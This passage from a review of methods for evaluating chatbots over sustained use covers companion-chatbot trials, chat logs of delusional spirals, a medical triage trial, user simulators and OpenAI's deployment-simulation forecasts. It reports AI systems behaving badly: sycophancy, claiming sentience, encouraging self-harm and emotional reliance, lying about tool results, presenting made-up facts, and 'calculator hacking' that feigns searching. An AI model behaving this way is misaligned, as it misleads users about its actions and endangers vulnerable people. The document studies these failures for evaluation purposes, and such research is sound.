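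Random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot. With daily time held constant, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though these advantages faded among heavy users. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the engaging voice. Holding constant something that the assignment changed can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the overall changes in loneliness and socialising over the four weeks could be seasonal.

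In the trial, ChatGPT's replies were empathetic more often in text (47% of messages) than in the neutral voice (29%), yet at average levels of use, text users became more dependent than neutral-voice users. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but a probe of warmth that treated empathetic replies as a sign of safety could have wrongly ranked text as safer.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale,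 but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

A short A/B test would therefore have overestimated how much people would like these versions a month later. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the four weeks, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The study assigned versions at random, which is good evidence that the model's behaviour caused the differences between groups. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

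Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could see a person's earlier chats, and found that this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought it was. This is compatible with the large effects of memory profiles on sycophancy, because Jain and colleagues measured the model's replies, while Kirk and colleagues measured users' opinions of the model. People may not notice that a model has started to agree with them more.

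Unusually, this trial can help connect a probe with effects on users. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 released models on 100 test prompts, using the same scale as for the five versions tested in the trial. The median model from 2025 scored 0.28, or mildly relationship-seeking, and the trial measured how people responded to versions scoring above and below that. Predicting a product's effects from its score still assumes that two models with the same score affect people in the same way.

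Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so repeated use can affect people even when the AI has no record of earlier chats. They chose dilemmas in which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

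None of these trials lasted longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys of Character.AI users, about a year apart, and links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But the participants chose to use the service themselves, so unhappiness might have led to the companionship as well as the reverse.

### Chat logs from people who report harm

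Severe harm is too rare for trials of this size to measure, and causing it deliberately would be unethical. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examined cases where it had already happened. The study collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families reported it. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

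A model labelled every message using 28 categories, and people checked a sample. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred users to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

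These logs are proof that such failures occur in deployment, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Every log contains signs of delusion because the researchers left out those without any. They classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users.

The researchers also can't tell from the logs what caused the harm. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations tended to go on more than twice as long. Affectionate replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and prompted the affectionate replies. The researchers had no diagnoses or other clinical records that might show what state the users were in beforehand.

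*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the same material to test how conversation history affects a model. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had newer models reply at each point. With 350 earlier messages added to the context, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, compared with 30.0% without them. The two rates may not come from the same user messages, though, because only messages sent late in a conversation have 350 messages before them.

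Another 100 messages of history raised delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points. The researchers had adjusted for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour, because a longer history could also have given the models more bad replies to imitate. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, so a sycophancy probe might not have detected the change.

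In the replay, GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The replay had none of the product's memory or system prompts, which may explain the drop. But the researchers had picked these stretches of chat because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so new replies would probably look better even if nothing else had changed. Choosing stretches by what the user wrote rather than how the chatbot replied would remove that second explanation.

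### Donated histories, synthetic histories or a panel

The researcher with the health assistant has three practical ways to add sustained use to her tests.

| | Main costs | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Donated histories | Recruitment, and removing personal details by hand | Only some people are willing to donate, and an older model usually wrote the replies |
| Synthetic histories | Little beyond the cost of running models | The invented user may lack whatever affects the replies in real cases |
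| A panel followed over time | Payments, staff and weeks or months of waiting | People drop out, and paid use may differ from ordinary use |

Donated histories can be fairly cheap. Jain and colleagues paid each student $75, a total of $2,850 for the 38 whose data they used. But more than 500 people had completed the screening survey, so the students who finished may not be typical even of students. Privacy is harder to protect in longer histories. For *DelusionEval*, eight researchers checked the conversations by hand for personal details, and they limited the main test to stretches of 20 messages because they couldn't reliably anonymise longer ones.

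A large number of histories can also come from very few people. In its guidance on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test. *DelusionEval* has 589 histories, but they come from 18 people, so they provide much less independent evidence than 589 histories from 589 people would.

Synthetic histories give the researcher more control. She can write a profile of an imaginary user, then make one copy with an added line about three false alarms and another with an unrelated line of the same length. She sends the same calm and frightened messages with each version. If the advice changes consistently with the false-alarm line but not with the unrelated one, the information about false alarms caused the change. But she will test only the histories she thinks of, which is why Anthropic asks researchers to explain how their simulated users may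 differ from real ones and to check them against real use where they can.

Anthropic also advises against testing through the API when the claim concerns a consumer chatbot. The advice matters especially for memory, because pasting a profile into a prompt only imitates what the product does. A cheap alternative is to open several test accounts in the health assistant itself, use each for a week so the product builds its own memories, and then send the pairs of messages.

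Only a panel can show how people's habits and moods change. It would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. At that trial's median pay of $12 an hour, twelve 15-minute sessions and a $10 bonus would cost $46 a person, or about $36,000 for 780 people, before fees and staff time. But if a serious failure affected one user in 10,000 over the period, a panel of that size would have less than an 8% chance of including at least one case.

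People also drop out of panel studies, and more drop out of longer ones. About 84% of the AI users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial completed all 12 sessions over three weeks. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 people (37%) answered the second survey a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. If the people a chatbot harmed most were also the least likely to reply, the survey would make the chatbot look safer than it was.

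The researcher could therefore keep the panel for measuring something the histories can't show, such as how often people check the assistant's advice with someone else in the first week and in the tenth.

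## Testing with real people, and when simulated users can stand in

The trials that followed chatbot users for weeks measured their moods and habits, but the researcher with the health assistant mainly wants to know whether someone with worrying symptoms makes the right decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured this in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and decided what to do as if it were happening to them at home.

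Three groups could chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on the list counted as correct. The researchers also put the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

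| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | up to about 48% | about the same as model users |

People with a chatbot did worse than the control group at working out what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which is where the figure of 48% comes from. The chatbot users were also no better at deciding what to do, a choice that guessing would get right 20% of the time.

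Testing the models alone would also have poorly predicted which one helped people most. On their own, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points on the course of action, but when participants used the models, the gap was at most a few points.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall in the first column, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a match and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the second question allowed only one answer, and accuracy still fell from an average of 56.3% for the models alone to about 43% for the participants.

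### Where the information was lost

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one only 69% of the time on average, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Information was therefore lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. In at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer seems not to have included one.

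Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One participant seems to have held information back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

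The models also made mistakes. One reply focused too much on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants also struggled to use what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A grader might well pass a reply that lists a heart attack alongside heartburn and a pulled muscle, but the user may go to bed believing it's heartburn. Researchers should therefore record what people decide as well as what the assistant advises.

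GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants with the same brain-haemorrhage scenario. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that it told the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the one who wrote "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. The transcripts show that their descriptions differed in more than wording, because only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign.

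The researcher will face the same ambiguity if she moves from her probe to real people. Her matched pairs isolate tone, but calm people writing in their own words may also leave facts out, so a trial would mix the effects of tone and missing facts. Tests that supply all the facts can't detect failures caused by missing ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, for example, required every message to contain all the clinical facts needed for the right answer.

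### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. The first used 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from the standard MedQA set. The study compared each of the three models with its users in each of the ten scenarios. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy on conditions in all 30 comparisons, and on the course of action in 26. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

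Exam scores also hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Noise explains some of this, because only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered brain haemorrhage, and a score from six questions can have a standard error of 20 points. But noise can't explain why the exam scores were almost always higher.

In the other test, GPT-4o played the participants. It received the same scenarios, with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and talked to each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so adding simulated patients did not make that question harder.

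The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

Bean and colleagues tested whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios by fitting a line that predicted people's accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a 10-point difference among people. For identifying conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20.

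The simulation predicted real users' accuracy on the course of action better than the slopes suggest, though Bean and colleagues call it only weakly predictive. Simulated accuracy was nearly always 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 for GPT-4o means that its real users scored about 33 percentage points higher in the scenarios that the simulated patients got right than in those they got wrong. With only ten scenarios, the uncertainty is large (±0.25 for that slope), but a company could have learned something from the simulation about where people would go wrong.

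### Newer models and replies to the trial

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now long out of date. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and said the company's current models are much better at answering health questions. That is very likely true, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge can't improve that figure much. To help people more, newer models would have to get better at asking about symptoms people leave out and at making the most important advice hard to overlook.

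A GP who worked on the trial argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, whose cases Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined, tested a newer product only on written cases, with no users who might leave out a symptom or misread the advice. A test without human users can't settle whether those problems remain.

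The closest thing to a replication is a much larger trial in China, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to the registry entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases and answered unaided, then answered again after using either a search engine or DeepSeek's V3 or R1 model. Because each person answered twice, the trial can measure how much each one improved, which Bean and colleagues couldn't do. The trial ended in July 2025, but the entry gives no results.

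The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with DeepSeek. This difference will need attention when results appear, because if hasty users get less out of a chatbot, the higher cutoff would make DeepSeek look better than it is.

The researcher therefore shouldn't use the 34.5% in a forecast for a current product. But she has good reason to measure the loss herself, because none of the tests without people would have shown how large it was.

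### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

User simulators, which are language models that play the user, are much cheaper than a trial. Some of the simulated patients' faults in the Oxford trial could also be peculiar to medicine or to the single GPT-4o prompt used there. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A simulator normally plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight. The agent can look up and alter bookings, and software then checks whether the final database is correct.

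Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers instead. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on those tasks and scored how closely each resembled the people, using what they call the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores cover communication style, how much information customers give at a time, how they express uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each D score averages several measures of the form

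similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the people's. For instance, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. For ECE, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, so 0.10 means the rates differ by about 10 percentage points. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

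The index was 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of people with one another. It was below 100 because people differ too. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Four models that developers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

| | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
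| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

Most of these differences make the agent's job easier. A person might start by asking for help with a return and giving only the name Sarah, while a simulator gives her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain that it's ridiculous, while simulators are more likely to politely suggest trying another way.

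The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A company relying on the simulator with the highest completion rate would have expected a failure rate of 22.2%, when the rate with people was 36.4%, or 1.6 times as high.

A simulator with a higher index can give a worse forecast. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (73.5 against 71.2), but its ECE was 0.172, while GPT-4o's was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-4o was therefore the better simulator for estimating how often the agent fails, even though it was far too polite. The index gives politeness and the other features of style as much weight as success rates, which suits a general measure of realism but not this purpose.

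Zhou and colleagues also rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found. In a small experiment with GPT-5-mini, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Even the 63.6% figure depends on who judges success. Of the conversations that the software marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. They judged a third of those it marked as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the software and the participants can be wrong, because τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and scoring, and a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the airline's rules forbid.

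### When simulated users have worked better

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models, none still current. In each conversation, a person used a model to solve a maths problem or write a document, then rated the model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and another model rated the assistants. When GPT-4o had only basic instructions, the simulated ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When it also had a detailed profile of each user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

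These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a good ranking doesn't require accurate failure rates. *SimulatorArena* is evidence that simulators can help with rankings, but it has little bearing on whether they get failure rates right.

The correlations may also overstate how well simulators rank models. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 combinations, each pairing a model with either a difficulty level or a type of document. If people and simulators agreed that conversations about harder problems went worse, the correlation for maths would rise even if they disagreed about which model was best.

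The profiles helped the simulator a good deal because GPT-4o had extracted them from each user's real conversation. They described details such as how long the user's messages were, whether they contained grammatical mistakes and which mathematical concepts the user understood, so the simulator was partly reconstructing a conversation that had already taken place. A company with a new product has no such conversations to draw on. A harder test would be whether the simulator could use profiles from one group of people to predict the ratings of another.

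The tasks also differ. When someone asks for help with a document, a rater can read the result. In the Oxford trial, the result depended on what a person noticed, believed and remembered after the conversation. Simulated patients don't skim the replies as a real person might.

Simulators can get failure rates wrong but still rank models correctly if they make the task easier for every model to a similar degree. For example, when simulated patients in the medical simulator *VeriSim* (2026) communicated less clearly, diagnostic accuracy fell from 79.2% to 63.1% for OpenBioLLM-70B, from 78.4% to 62.8% for Meditron-70B, and from 64.2% to 41.8% for BioMistral-7B. The models' ranking stayed the same.

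That won't hold if models differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary. Suppose assistant A gives the right advice to 90% of users who report every symptom, and assistant B to 85%. If a user leaves out an important symptom, A doesn't ask about it and is right only 50% of the time, while B asks and is right 80% of the time. A will therefore score higher with a simulator that always reports every symptom. But if half of real users leave out an important symptom, A is right 70% of the time and B 82.5%.

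Developers can build simulators that hold information back. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that gives each imaginary patient a private record and a set level of openness for the first message, then crosses facts off the record as the patient reveals them. Its conversation patterns come from 10,965 real health chats. The developers used it to produce training data, so this isn't evidence that it predicts failures. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) warns that conclusions about an assistant may depend on which collection of conversations the simulator learned from.

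In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients behave realistically by modelling their psychology. One model, the Observer, turns a patient's profile into a network of linked events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations. For example, anxiety might be linked to difficulty concentrating. A second model, the Actor, plays the patient and keeps some of the links hidden until something in the conversation brings them out. During training, the Observer tries to rebuild the network from the conversation alone, and the Actor learns to favour conversations that let the Observer do this accurately.

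Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three older simulators. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One praised the exhausted, few-word answers of a severely depressed patient, which the simulated customers in τ-bench did not give. For staying in role, SimAI scored 3.87, while the best of the older simulators scored 4.47.

Li and colleagues then used 42 simulated patients to test how three models, all since superseded, handle long conversations with vulnerable people. GPT-4o came out as the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such patients themselves, which is some reason to trust SimAI for finding kinds of failure. But the training rewards agreement with SimAI's own network rather than with what real patients do. Li and colleagues acknowledge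 that a simulator that professionals find realistic may still not behave like a real patient, and that their safety estimates depend on its validity.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

The researcher can use simulated users for most of her testing if she first checks them against a small number of people. She should start by choosing the outcome to compare, such as the share of people with urgent symptoms who end the conversation planning to wait. Judging whether the simulated conversations look realistic is not a substitute for this comparison. *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models' ratings of simulated patients contradicted experts' judgements. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that people who judge conversations one at a time can miss differences that only show up across many of them. For example, a single calm, well-organised patient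 is believable, so someone reading one conversation would not notice that all the simulated patients are like that.

Next she runs the human study. If she plans to test 200 scenarios eventually, she could pick 20 at random and recruit people to play the patients. Suppose 30% of people plan to wait after using one version of the assistant, and 20% after using another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she needs about 290 people per version. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each. At that rate, 580 people for two versions would cost about £1,300, plus fees and staff time.

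She then runs her candidate simulators on the same 20 scenarios with the same two versions. Suppose she gets these results:

| Planning to wait | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Version B | 20% | 10% | 31% |

Simulator 1 is the one to use for comparing further changes to the assistant, because it ranks the two versions correctly, even though both its rates are half those found with real people. Simulator 2 is almost exactly right about version A, and its average over the two versions is closer to the average with real people, but relying on it would lead her to release the worse version.

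If she needs a rate, she can use the human results to correct the simulator:

corrected rate = simulated rate in all scenarios + (human rate − simulated rate) in the shared scenarios

If simulator 1 gives 12% for version A over all 200 scenarios, the corrected rate is 12 + (30 − 15) = 27%. This method is standard in survey statistics and relies on the shared scenarios having been picked at random.

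The correction is worth making only if the simulated rates help predict which scenarios cause trouble for people. Let r be the correlation between the human and simulated rates across scenarios. If both rates vary by the same amount and the simulator covers very many scenarios, the variance of the corrected rate is 2(1 − r) times the variance she would get from the human results alone. At r = 0.8 this factor is 0.4, which is equivalent to testing two and a half times as many scenarios with people. At r = 0.5 she gains nothing. At r = 0, which is roughly what Bean and colleagues found for conditions, the correction doubles the variance, and she would do better to use the human results alone.

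If she adjusts the simulator to match people better, she should test it on different people's conversations, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, because it may have learned only the quirks of the first group. She also has to repeat the comparison when the assistant changes substantially. For example, a new version that asks eight questions before giving any advice might do well with a simulator that answers all eight, even if real people give up after three.

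The graders need checking too. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a system for testing medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated patients based on real conversations. In one Kenyan test, the chatbot referred a patient with vaginal bleeding to a clinician instead of treating the case as an emergency. The evaluators rated this one triage level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. A disagreement like that could change the failure rate more than the choice of simulator does.

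Once the simulator has passed these checks, she can run it thousands of times to compare versions and search for rare failures. Zhou and colleagues suggest then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. *SIM-UT* also recommends monitoring the live product, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

### What role-playing leaves out

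The people in these studies were mostly acting. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, but these left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. This is a serious gap when studying the tone effect, because a participant pretending to have chest pain isn't frightened and can only act out fear in their messages.

A written scenario also changes what the user knows. It describes the symptoms clearly, and participants can copy from it, while real patients have to notice their symptoms and put them into words. But real patients can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they press on it. Role-playing could therefore make people look better or worse at using the assistant than they are. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told CNA that people may interact with chatbots differently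 when their own health is at stake.

One compromise is to base the task on each participant's own interests or experience. Dou and colleagues let participants choose a maths problem that interested them or write about their own topic, because randomly assigned problems and topics had led to shallow conversations. The researcher could recruit people who recently saw a doctor about chest symptoms and ask them to describe those symptoms to the assistant as they first noticed them. However, these people would already know their diagnosis, which could affect what they mention.

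*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with the trained actors who play patients in medical schools, because privacy rules make real conversations hard to obtain. Actors follow a brief too, so a simulator could match them closely and repeat their mistakes about patients.

Some studies involve real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, report a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China who used chatbots for their own illnesses. One, a 21-year-old with a perforated eardrum, had 13 medical visits and used eight different AI tools. Unlike a participant who has a single conversation about an invented illness, a patient like her can compare one assistant's answer with another's, or with what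 her doctor said.

Finally, role-players state a decision but don't have to act on it. Choosing the emergency department on a form takes a second, whereas a real patient may have to find a babysitter at midnight and then wait for hours. Some of the people who made the right choice in the trial would probably have stayed at home if they had really been ill.

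## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A company that has already released a product has a record of what real users wrote, whereas role-players can only imagine a user's problem. In deployment simulation, the company gives a new model the opening parts of those recorded conversations, lets it write the next reply, and counts how often that reply fails. OpenAI introduced the method in June 2026 after testing it on several releases of ChatGPT.

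### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, divide it into five steps:

1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the conversation prefix, which ends with that message, and delete everything after it.
2. **Generate.** The new model writes the next reply, in a setup as close to the real product as they can make it.
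3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** They add any new kinds of failure to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. **Remeasure.** After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

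Because the sampling is random, each subject comes up about as often as it does in real use. Yu and colleagues instead multiplied a benchmark score by a guess about how often users ask for something, which random sampling makes unnecessary. Keeping the graders fixed keeps the forecast and the outcome comparable.

A replay estimates the failure rate but doesn't isolate the effect of any one cause. To test the effect of tone, the researcher with the health assistant could combine replay with her probe by taking prefixes from real conversations and rewriting the last message in a calmer or more frightened tone.

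Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering, all since superseded. GPT-5 served only as the starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later releases. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure: eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

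### Forecasting the direction of a change

A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models fail. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

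Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed, but three of the five concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of the challenging prompts. The prompts therefore predicted neither a rise nor a fall, which the researchers counted as wrong. Always forecasting a rise would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases, one more than the challenging prompts and four fewer than the simulation.

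When small changes are included, the simulation predicted correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those for which OpenAI has no challenging prompts, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

The 54% figure is weak evidence about rating probes, because the challenging prompts are real messages that the models answered in ordinary prose. A probe that asks for a number from 1 to 5 looks less like real use, but it can focus on one specific failure, so it might forecast better or worse than the challenging prompts.

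### Forecasting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. With that error, the forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be either 15 or about 6.7 times. Over 60 forecasts (20 kinds of failure in three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

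In the published figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2's old rates predict the actual failure rates about as well as the forecasts do. The forecasts correlate with the actual rates at 0.88 and the old rates at 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. Even reusing old rates gives a high correlation because some of these failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common.

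| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for lying about tools and for violent wrongdoing were very accurate, and a forecast of no change would have been wrong for both. For the last three rows, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

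Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat that assumption overall. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the K failures they later found in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was not better (p = 0.66). Common failures have the most influence on this average. A large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled a large loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking then tipped the result against the simulation. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been about level.

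The simulation did better where rates had changed. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence that the method helps when the old rates are a poor guide. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and using the old rates as a forecast is bound to do badly on failures chosen because their rates changed.

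The challenging prompts can't forecast a rate directly, because the share of deliberately difficult prompts on which a model fails is much higher than its failure rate in real use. For each kind of failure, Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α · log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

For GPT-5.4, the median error of these estimates was 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the simulation on the same nine kinds of failure. The fitted line was inaccurate when a test score reached zero. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The researcher could convert her probe scores into failure rates in the same way if she had both for several releases of the health assistant. Three releases would barely be enough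 to fit the line and too few to check it.

The results above come from forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on April 20, 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They had registered an earlier set on March 6, before the release, and then improved the simulation. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

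The April forecasts beat the challenging prompts at p = 0.006. The researchers later found a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They don't treat this result as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction. The study is good evidence that replayed conversations carry information about real failure rates, but it has not yet shown that forecasts made before a release beat simple alternatives.

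### Errors from the test environment and from changed traffic

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Such an error could occur because people ask a new model for different things than in the replayed conversations, or because the model behaves differently in the test setup than in the product.

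Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release:

forecast / actual rate = traffic error × environment error

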